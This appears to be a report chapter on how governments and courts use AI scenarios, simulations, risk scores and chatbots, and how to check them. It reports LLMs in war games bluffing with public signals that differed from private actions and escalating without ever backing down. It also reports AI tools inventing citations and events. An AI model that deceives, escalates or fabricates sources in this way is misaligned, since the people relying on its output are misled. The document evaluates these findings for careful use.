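Respondents' most common reservation, at 30 per cent, was that outputs were unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others complained that they depended on English-language, Western and historical data, which would matter in a scan of a small port town. Only 27 per cent of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines. In the public sector, 53 per cent thought they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 93 per cent in the private sector.

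The organisers recruited from three professional networks, so the results may not represent foresight staff in general. They also measured opinions, not the quality of participants' scenarios. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43 per cent called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not. The World Economic Forum and OECD conclude that experience makes people value the tools more. But people who saw little use in the tools may have stopped using them or never started.

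### Simulated citizens and officials

A ministry can also use LLMs to imitate the people a policy affects. Staff write a short profile for each imaginary resident, such as a 58-year-old nurse who commutes by ferry, ask the LLM to answer a question as that person, and count the answers. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) reviews earlier work in which carefully chosen profiles produced answers distributed roughly like those in real surveys. One team later built more than a thousand simulated people and compared their answers with survey patterns. The review warns that results can change with the wording and order of the prompts.

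Staff can test a simulated population on a question they have already asked real residents, provided that nobody has published the results. If 40 per cent of residents supported an earlier fare increase and 55 per cent of the simulated ones do, the simulation is off by 15 percentage points. Adding more profiles will not reduce this error. A random sample of 1,000 real people has a margin of error of about three points, but 1,000 simulated answers can agree closely and still be off by 15. Passing one such test is also weak evidence that the simulation will be accurate on new subjects.

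It is safer to use simulated people to look for objections. A simulated nurse's answers may point to a problem with night shifts, which staff can then check with the hospital. A ministry that asks only simulated residents has not consulted the public. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop in which generative AI helped real participants create scenarios. The workshop was part of a project on the future of recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås, and the researchers designed it to give participants a larger role in the process.

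Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan asked an LLM, GPT-5 nano, to act as the mayor of a city of one million during an epidemic. Each week, the LLM received the recent case numbers and set business restrictions between 0 (fully open) and 1 (fully closed). A standard disease model then calculated the spread over the next seven days. The simulation covered a year, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

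In the simpler of two simulated cities, adding one paragraph on how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them cut the year's cases by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten simulated mayors increased cases by about a third without that paragraph, but cut them by about half with it.

Averaging usually reduces random errors, so the increase is surprising. The researchers attribute it to occasional bad decisions by single mayors, and their equations show how this could happen. Without restrictions, each infected person initially infects two others, and full closure cuts transmission by 80 per cent. If all ten mayors choose a closure level of 0.65, each case leads to 2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.65) = 0.96 new cases, and the epidemic shrinks. If one of them switches to 0, the average level falls to 0.585, each case leads to about 1.06 new ones, and the epidemic grows.

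Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan say that the better-informed decisions were of higher quality, but they mainly measured the number of cases. Although the prompt also asked the mayor to protect the economy, they did not measure economic losses, so a mayor who closed everything for a year would have scored very well. The experiment still supports explaining the relevant causes in the prompt, and it gives officials a reason not to assume that ten copies of an LLM will correct one another.

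### War games played by LLMs

Defence ministries have long run war games in which people play rival leaders responding to a developing crisis. LLMs can play many more games and write down reasons for every move, so analysts can use them to generate scenarios in bulk.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal could differ from the action, so a side could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only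 the side whose action was replaced knew that it was accidental.

No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Earlier studies from 2024 had also found that LLMs tended to escalate, usually in simpler games with a single decision.

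The results depended heavily on whether a scenario had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate against the other models fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. Each percentage comes from only four to eight games, and newer models have since replaced all three players, so the rankings are of little use to a ministry today. The effect of the deadline is still a good reason to play every game both with and without one.

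Payne recommends using such simulations only after they have been calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. His own tournament had no human players, so it cannot show how often people in the same positions would have backed down. Real leaders sometimes back down, as when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. A defence ministry that relied on these 21 games would have had no scenario in which either side gave way. The rules may have contributed to this, because every game ended with a winner and a loser.

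### Testing a set of scenarios

Staff can check most weaknesses of AI-generated scenarios in an afternoon, though missing events take longer.

Four stories with different names may describe nearly the same future. An official can check this by repeating the request with two other models and with reworded prompts, each time in a new conversation, and recording the value of every driver at the end of each story. If twelve stories about the ferry all end with the fish plant open, the set lacks a story in which it closes. As with forecasts, agreement between the models is only weak evidence that the plant will survive.

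Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, avoids the problem by not using an LLM. People write down the possible events, the conditions each one requires and the starting situation, and the program searches for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can reach. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace, but sequences of up to five events led to eight different outcomes. The program does not favour familiar futures, but it cannot produce an event that nobody wrote into its rules.

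An official with dozens of scenarios may want an LLM to help rate them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, used ten measures, including plausibility, usefulness, specificity and novelty. Workers rated 450 scenarios about their own jobs. For the automatic ratings, the researchers used a model from a different family than the one that generated the scenarios, because models tend to give their own output higher scores. When two models rated the scenarios as positive, neutral or negative, their ratings for plausibility matched 98.9 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive if nearly every scenario seemed plausible. Their ratings differed most on novelty, so people should judge novelty themselves.

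Length can distort those judgements. *Reasoning Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which compared financial scenarios from several models, found a correlation of 0.80 between novelty and elaboration for GPT-4o. More original scenarios may contain more detail, but raters may also mistake detail for originality. An official can reduce that risk by having colleagues rate two-sentence summaries before they see the full scenarios.

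A department can test a model for political slant using the method in Chupilkin's *Left Leaning Models* (2025). He told an LLM that it was a minister or central bank governor and asked how strongly it supported a policy, from 0 to 100. Each prompt listed seven predicted effects of the policy, each either high or low. He used all 128 combinations for each of five policies and ran each of the 640 prompts 100 times. Every effect appears equally often with every combination of the others, so the difference between average support when an effect is high and when it is low shows how much that effect matters. GPT-4o mini's support averaged 69 when unemployment was low and 53 when it was high. High growth raised the average only from 60 to 63. High inequality and high environmental harm each lowered it by about 14 points, high public debt by 9 and high inflation by 7.

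When Chupilkin tested four other models on one of the policies, they also reacted most strongly to unemployment. He concludes that LLMs lean left on economics. That conclusion depends partly on the effect sizes he chose. The high and low versions of growth were only 1.5 percentage points apart, and a larger gap might have changed the models' answers more. He also did not give the same prompts to human ministers. All five models are now old, so a department should run the test on the model it uses. Testing three effects in two versions each takes only eight prompts, and running each prompt twenty times would give 160 answers.

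The test measures recommendations, but a story may be slanted in other ways. Staff can look for this by requesting scenarios for two opposite policies, such as a 10 per cent rise and a 10 per cent cut in the same tax. If every story about the rise ends in recovery and every story about the cut ends in unrest, they should ask which assumptions produced the difference, though some of it may reflect real economics.

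LLMs may also adapt a scenario to the view of the person asking. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that some innovation managers used ChatGPT to confirm what they already believed, while others used it to look up information or delegated the whole task. An official can check for this by giving the model the same facts in three new conversations, saying in one that she supports closing the ferry, in another that she opposes it, and in the third giving no opinion. Because answers also vary by chance, she would need to repeat each version several times. If the town does well mainly in the scenarios written for a supporter, she should use the neutral prompt and keep her opinion out of the background material too.

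Checking for invented sources is simpler. Staff mark every statement about the past or present, open its source and confirm that the source supports it. They should delete anything they cannot trace, including details that seem harmless. This check would have caught the football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police. Staff cannot rely on asking the same LLM whether its sources are real, because that answer may also be false.

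Events missing from the scenarios are harder to detect. Respondents to the World Economic Forum and OECD survey thought that AI struggled to identify low-probability signals and disruptions because it draws on existing knowledge. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their program on six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time. But random choice is a low standard, since anyone who follows the news can name some hostile neighbours. The researchers also wrote the program after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion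 of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

An LLM may reproduce the Suez blockage from its training data, so officials should test it on events from after its knowledge cutoff, with web search switched off, or save today's scenarios and check them a year later against what happened. For a quicker check, they can ask several colleagues and outside experts to each write down five unlikely but damaging events before anyone sees the AI output. If the LLM's scenarios leave out most of these events, staff should add the missing ones that matter and test the policy again.

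### Use in real decisions

The clearest examples of AI affecting government decisions come from scanning. Pérez-Ortiz describes a system in the Australian state of Victoria that monitored symptoms reported across hospitals. Within four months it had helped policymakers identify and deal with six public health problems. In Uganda, a United Nations project analysed radio broadcasts for public concerns, and the results informed the planning of development projects. Both systems detected things that were already happening rather than producing scenarios of the future.

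Published work on AI-generated scenarios mostly describes trials. Picavet and colleagues call the Australian project a pilot, and the Borås workshop tested a method. *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design* presents a prototype that its developers tried on three cases, in environmental, electoral and labour regulation. The OECD staff prepared for real meetings, but those meetings were about their own organisation's plans. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future came closer to lawmaking with an AI-assisted study, published in 2025, of how humanoid robots could affect society into the 2040s.

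Figures on general AI use do not show how often AI-generated scenarios affect policy. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2024 report in which 37 per cent of UK government departments were actively using AI, but that figure covers every kind of use. The practitioner survey shows that many foresight staff develop scenarios with AI, but it did not cover what ministers did with them. Officials may also use a chatbot without telling their superiors, as happened at West Midlands Police.

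## Using risk scores, AI analyses and simulations in a court case

Judges often have to deal with AI output that somebody else chose, whereas a ministry can decide whether to commission a scenario. Court staff may put a risk score in the file before a bail hearing, and a lawyer may want to show the jury a computer reconstruction of a crash. Some judges now also ask AI tools for analyses. Lawyers can usually challenge a score or a reconstruction in open court, but they may never learn that the judge asked a chatbot about their argument.

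### How the Public Safety Assessment produces a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool that many American courts use before trial. Staff take nine facts from official records: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, any hearings missed in the past two years, any missed before that, and any earlier sentence to custody. The PSA uses these facts to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime.

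The score for missed hearings uses only some of the nine facts:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

Staff then convert the total, from 0 to 7, to the six-point scale. A defendant with a pending charge, an old conviction and one hearing missed last year has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which converts to 4 on the scale. If his lawyer shows that another man with the same name missed the hearing, his total drops to 2 points, which converts to 3. Anyone can do this sum by hand, so a defence lawyer can catch a clerk's mistake before the hearing.

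The points seem to be rounded to whole numbers from the results of logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, gives this account and identifies only one risk tool in use that relies on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about its formula, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it concluded that it is also close to a weighted sum.

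A formula can use only recorded information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may also notice things that could be informative, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that her own tiredness or the defendant's manner may influence her too. A judge who departs from a score should therefore be able to name the fact it leaves out.

### What an accuracy of 0.64 to 0.73 means

Researchers usually measure a risk tool's accuracy by its area under the curve, or AUC. For a tool that predicts missed hearings, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed a hearing had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who attended, with a tie counting as half. A tool that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

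Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one defendant went on to have the predicted outcome and another did not, the tools gave the first a higher risk score in about 64 to 73 of 100 such pairs. Studies of tools used at sentencing ranged more widely, from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

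The AUC measures only ranking. If a supplier halved every probability its tool produced, the AUC would stay the same, even though a defendant with a 40 per cent chance of missing court would appear to have a 20 per cent chance. A judge who wants to know what "4 out of 6" means in her own court needs calibration figures, ideally local ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration figures.

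### The cut-off is a choice of values

Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing if released. A tool labels each defendant "high risk" or not, and it correctly labels 70 per cent of those who would miss the hearing and 70 per cent of those who would attend. Because it has only two categories, its AUC is also 0.70, which is within the range for real pretrial tools.

| | Would miss the hearing | Would attend | Total |
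|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 flagged defendants, about 21 per cent, would miss the hearing. A judge who hears "70 per cent accurate" and "high risk" could easily believe that the man in front of her will probably abscond, when the chance that he will turn up is roughly four in five. The error comes from forgetting that far more people attend than don't, so the 30 per cent of attenders who are wrongly flagged outnumber the absentees who are correctly flagged.

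Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the event being predicted is rare. The tool is right about 700 people, while a clerk who predicted that everyone would attend would be right about 900. But the tool is still informative, because the defendants it flags are more than four times as likely to miss the hearing as the others.

Now suppose the court raises the cut-off, so that the tool flags only 40 of the 100 people who would miss the hearing and 90 of the 900 who would attend. This spares 180 people an unnecessary flag, but the tool fails to flag 30 more people who would miss the hearing. Whether that is a good exchange cannot be settled with statistics, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

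The choice of cut-off implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If the court detained all 340 people under the lower cut-off, it would prevent 70 missed hearings and needlessly jail 270 people. That makes sense only if one missed hearing is at least 270 ÷ 70, or about 3.9, times as bad as one unnecessary detention. Few people would accept that for shoplifting. If the court only texted the 340 people a reminder of the date, the same cut-off would be easy to defend, and an even lower one might be better.

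Someone has to decide what happens at each score, and for the PSA, that is set by local policy. A judge can find out who set the cut-off, what share of people with that score missed a hearing, and what the court meant to do with them. She is free to disagree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### State v. Loomis

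The leading American ruling on risk scores concerns the sentencing of Eric Loomis. In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, connected him with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the court received before sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

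Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, but the score described how people like him behaved. It also took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind his COMPAS risk score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone could live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. But judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for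 the sentence.

The court also required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how it weighs the factors;
- the score rests on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- the tool used a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
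- its developers designed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case argued that such warnings would do little because judges would not know how sceptical to be. A busy judge who is warned that the score may be unreliable for Wisconsin has no means of finding out whether a "high" should be a "medium". Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked even after repeatedly questioning the lawyers.

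The distinction between considering a score and letting it determine the sentence is also hard to enforce. A judge who would have given five years without the score might give six after reading it. She could truthfully list the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record as reasons independent of the score, because they would support either sentence. An appeal court reading her reasons could not tell that the score had added a year.

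One argument for the Wisconsin ruling in Loomis's case is that judges have always relied on things nobody can inspect, such as a probation officer's hunch or their own. Outsiders can at least test a risk score on thousands of cases, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. This argument is much stronger for a tool such as the PSA, whose point system is public, than for one whose owner keeps the formula secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

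### What judges ask AI tools to do

Judges get no warning label when they open a chatbot themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how often this happens. The survey went out in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the United States, and 112 replied.

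More than 60 per cent of those judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so daily or weekly, and 38.4 per cent never had. Legal research was the most common use (30 per cent), followed by reviewing documents (15.5 per cent). Five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". Judges used tools built into legal databases more than general chatbots. The most used tool was Westlaw's AI research tool (38.4 per cent), followed by ChatGPT (28.6 per cent).

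Random selection makes this better evidence than a poll of volunteers at a conference, but 78 per cent of the judges sampled did not answer. If none of those judges used AI, the true share in the sample would be about 14 per cent, and if all of them did, about 91 per cent, though neither extreme is likely. Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves, saying in one answer that they did not use AI in their work and in another that they used a listed tool, in some cases weekly. Only six appeals judges responded, so the survey provides almost no information about them.

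Judges may know even less about how their staff use AI. They reported that other staff used it for legal research in 39.8 per cent of chambers, though some admitted that they weren't sure. A third of the judges permitted it, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, in which ten of the 11 cases cited were fake.

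Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, uses the tools more than most. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report by Wu, describes how Rodriguez uploads the filings before a hearing and gets a timeline that would take a clerk 30 to 45 minutes or longer. He may also ask for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument or questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, has gone further and used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

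Courts have started to organise their use of AI. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. The pilot is limited for now to certain civil motions. The company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its tool. Florida's 14th Circuit Court is testing AI tools on both old and active cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that preliminary results were "very positive", but he gave no error rates. The old cases are the more useful test because staff can compare the AI analysis with a file a court has already worked through.

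### Checking a timeline, a critique or a predicted outcome

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the New York courts' AI rules by an author who works in one of those courts, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A judge can catch a false quotation or misstated date in an AI-generated timeline by checking each entry against the filings, but she can't tell from reading the timeline that the tool skipped a letter. The only way to find that omission is to redo the work that the tool was supposed to save.

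The judge can give both sides the timeline before the hearing and ask what is missing, since each side's lawyers have a strong reason to look. This takes little effort and works even if the judge has no idea how the tool selects events, but it doesn't work if the timeline stays in chambers.

Requests for weak points have a different problem, since the wording determines which weaknesses the judge sees. Rodriguez gave Wu the hypothetical example of an age discrimination claim in which he would ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. Such a list saves hours of reading depositions, but it will leave out a manager's praise for the plaintiff's experience because the request doesn't cover it. A judge can reduce the imbalance by also asking, in the same terms, for evidence against discrimination, and by always asking for the weaknesses in both sides' arguments rather than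 just one side's.

A judge needs to take more care when she asks an AI for the likely outcome. If she asks "Will the appeal court reverse me if I admit this statement?", the answer is a forecast, and court staff could check the accuracy of a few hundred such forecasts. But she decides motions herself, so an answer to "Who is likely to win this motion?" is either a prediction of her own behaviour or a recommendation, and she should treat it as a recommendation.

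New York's courts allow judges to delegate drafting to AI, but not judgement, and advise them to check its output independently. They also consider general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for legal research. Williams objects that the rules require judges to be careful without giving them the information they need to do so effectively. A judge needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how often reviewers catch them, and no body of evidence on legal AI covers all three. When the New York courts approve a tool, they vouch for its safety, not its suitability for a given task.

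The best-known error rate comes from a 2024 Stanford study and is already old. The study found mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from the AI tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, companies that also supply the federal courts. Both companies told Wu that their tools have improved a lot since then. That is plausible because the underlying models have changed quickly, but a court that is paying for a tool could ask for its current error rate.

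### Asking an LLM what a word means

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, the sense in which most people would understand the words. They usually consult dictionaries to find it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that they might also consult LLMs.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed a trampoline at ground level, and a child was hurt on it. Dictionaries did not settle whether the work counted as landscaping, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it did. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion tentatively proposing that LLMs could be one tool among several. He argued that they learn from enormous amounts of everyday language, take account of context and are available to anyone. He added that judges rarely explain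 why they chose a particular dictionary, but they can publish their prompts. He acknowledged that LLMs hallucinate, that they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that lawyers might try to manipulate them.

A few months later, the court in *United States v. Deleon* had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him without touching him. Newsom asked each of three LLMs ten times what the phrase meant. The 30 answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning. He found the variation reassuring because he thought ordinary people's answers would also differ slightly if asked in the street.

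Waldon, Schneider and colleagues gave the fullest reply in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025). A chatbot is a commercial product, and its makers adjust it after the initial training so that people will like its answers. Its definition of "landscaping" therefore reflects those adjustments as well as how people use the word. A judge also can't tell from a fluent explanation which examples of usage lie behind it. Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that LLMs' answers about legal meaning changed considerably with the phrasing of the question.

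The critics have the stronger argument about the 30 answers. As with simulated residents, ten replies from one model are not the views of ten people, and their agreement shows only that the model answers consistently. Newsom's comparison with dictionaries is harder to dismiss, because a dictionary is also a commercial product whose editors made choices that the judge can't see. But a dictionary wasn't written in response to the judge's question, and she can't influence its definition by rephrasing. If the meaning of a word decides a case, a survey of ordinary readers answers the question more directly than a dictionary or an LLM. A judge can more safely use an LLM to suggest uses of the word that she hadn't considered, which she can then look for in real texts.

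### When one side has the better advocate

Judges are supposed to respond to arguments, so an LLM would be a bad assistant if its answer never changed in response to what the lawyers wrote, and equally bad if it always sided with the more skilful brief. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) devised a way to measure where a given model falls between these extremes.

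The researchers took 15 appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which the researchers treated as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. An LLM summarised the facts and the main arguments. Other LLMs, of differing ability, then acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. A further set acted as judges, and each received the facts and competing arguments and had to choose a side.

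Having the same advocates swap sides can show whether a judge model is responding more to the case or to the advocacy. For example, a model might favour the tenant in 80 per cent of runs when the tenant has the stronger advocate. If it still favours the tenant in 78 per cent of runs after the swap, it is responding mostly to the case. If the figure falls to 35 per cent, it is responding mostly to the advocates. The test doesn't measure accuracy, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

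Suttle and Lillis also changed the order of the arguments, compared the models' preferences with those of human experts, and tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. Those checks matter because a stronger brief often contains better legal arguments, which should influence a model, whereas the order of the briefs should not. Earlier studies they review found that larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, but mostly on moral or factual questions with a single persuader. Their own experiment is closer to a courtroom, except that the advocates were machines and all the cases were hard. In an easy case, a good model should reach the right answer however well the other side writes.

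A court can use a few closed cases to adapt the method to its own tool. The danger is greatest when a company's lawyers face a tenant who has no lawyer. Before asking for an analysis, the judge could have the tool write the strongest argument for each party from the same record. She could then run the analysis twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time. If the answer changes, it depends on something other than the merits.

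Irrelevant details of a case can sway a model, as advocacy can. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models an employment discrimination case and changed only the company's prestige. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's average award rose from $13.9 million to $21.8 million when the company was prestigious. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. This was a small test of 2025 models, with ten runs per prompt, so the exact ratios mean little, but the spread is reason enough for a judge never to take a damages figure from a single run.

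### Reconstructions and simulations as evidence

A party who offers AI output as evidence has a stake in what it shows. After a collision at a crossroads, for example, the plaintiff's lawyer might give an AI system a few seconds of dashcam footage, some photographs and details of the skid marks, and the system might produce a smooth video of the defendant's car entering the crossroads at 48 miles an hour.

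The judge first has to establish what the video is for. If a witness has already testified to the speed, the jury can judge the witness, and the video only makes her account clearer. If the figure of 48 comes from the system, the video adds a claim that no witness has made. A generated video also has to show parts of the scene that no camera recorded. The colour of the traffic light, for example, may come from a photograph or may just be what usually appears in such scenes. The party presenting the video should therefore mark which elements come from evidence and which the system supplied.

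When an expert witness in a US federal court uses such a system, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. It is unclear whether the rule also applies when a party instead offers the output through someone who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) puts it. The committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

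A note to the latest draft suggests what a judge should consider. Applied to the collision, its main questions are:

- Did the system learn from data that represent this kind of case, such as wet roads and heavy vehicles?
- Has anyone validated it in similar conditions, for example on staged crashes where the true speed was known?
- What records does it keep, and can someone else reproduce the video from the same inputs?
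- Have people independent of the developer tested it, and can the defendant's side get access to it?
- Has the defendant received as much information as a human expert would have had to disclose?

Under the note, a court should usually find the method unproven if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A party can overcome this with expert testimony on how the developers trained the system and on validation studies that found a low error rate. This compromise is sensible because accurate results on staged crashes are better evidence than a persuasive account of the software. However, two hundred tests in sunny weather would be weak evidence of the system's accuracy for a crash on ice.

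### The text and status of proposed Rule 707

The committee first published the rule for comment in August 2025. That version applied the Rule 702 standard to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commentators found the term too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared that it would cover routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts.

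The committee revised the draft in May 2026. It now covers a "product of artificial intelligence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party offering it must show that it meets the same four requirements as an expert's opinion under Rule 702. Doing so "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. Facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof are exempt.

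The draft is not law and may never become law. On 7 May the committee decided not to put the revised version out for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At the committee's expert panels on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). This is difficult because the draft defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which could include a spreadsheet projecting lost wages. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

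Supporters and opponents disagree partly about whether the problem exists yet. Some commentators told the committee that there was nothing to fix and that it should wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Waiting hurts defendants in those cases because they cannot cross-examine a program, but a rushed definition would leave lawyers arguing for years over which software it covers.

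In an abstract quoted by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. His alternative is to apply hearsay law, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and an AI system can't be cross-examined, though that could equally be a reason to exclude the statement.

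Rule 707 would apply only when a party admits that AI produced the evidence. If the plaintiff claimed the crash video was genuine footage, the dispute would be about its authenticity, and the current standard for proving authenticity is low. The committee has drafted a separate rule for suspected deepfakes. The opponent would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not put this draft forward either, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

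Neither draft would cover risk scores used in bail or sentencing hearings, because the federal evidence rules generally do not apply there. The rules also do not govern a judge's own legal research, so a judge could hold a full hearing on the reliability of a crash simulation and then ask a chatbot about the same case without any such hearing.

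## How AI output shifts a person's judgement

If a risk score leads a judge to add a year to a sentence, she may not notice its influence, and an appeal court is even less likely to. Psychologists can detect such shifts by giving many people the same case, changing only the number they see first, and comparing the average decisions.

Most of these experiments predate LLMs, and their numbers came from a prosecutor, a journalist or a roll of the dice. They are still relevant to AI, because an AI system that proposes a criminal sentence or forecasts a backlog also gives the decision-maker a number.

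### Sentences that followed the dice

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich (2006) describes a similar experiment that she and two colleagues ran on lawyers.

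In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They stated whether it was too low, too high or about right, then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences than those who had seen the three-month one.

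Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers rolled dice and wrote down the result as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce the same two numbers. Although 79 per cent of the participants called the demand irrelevant to their decision, sentences were longer when the demand was higher.

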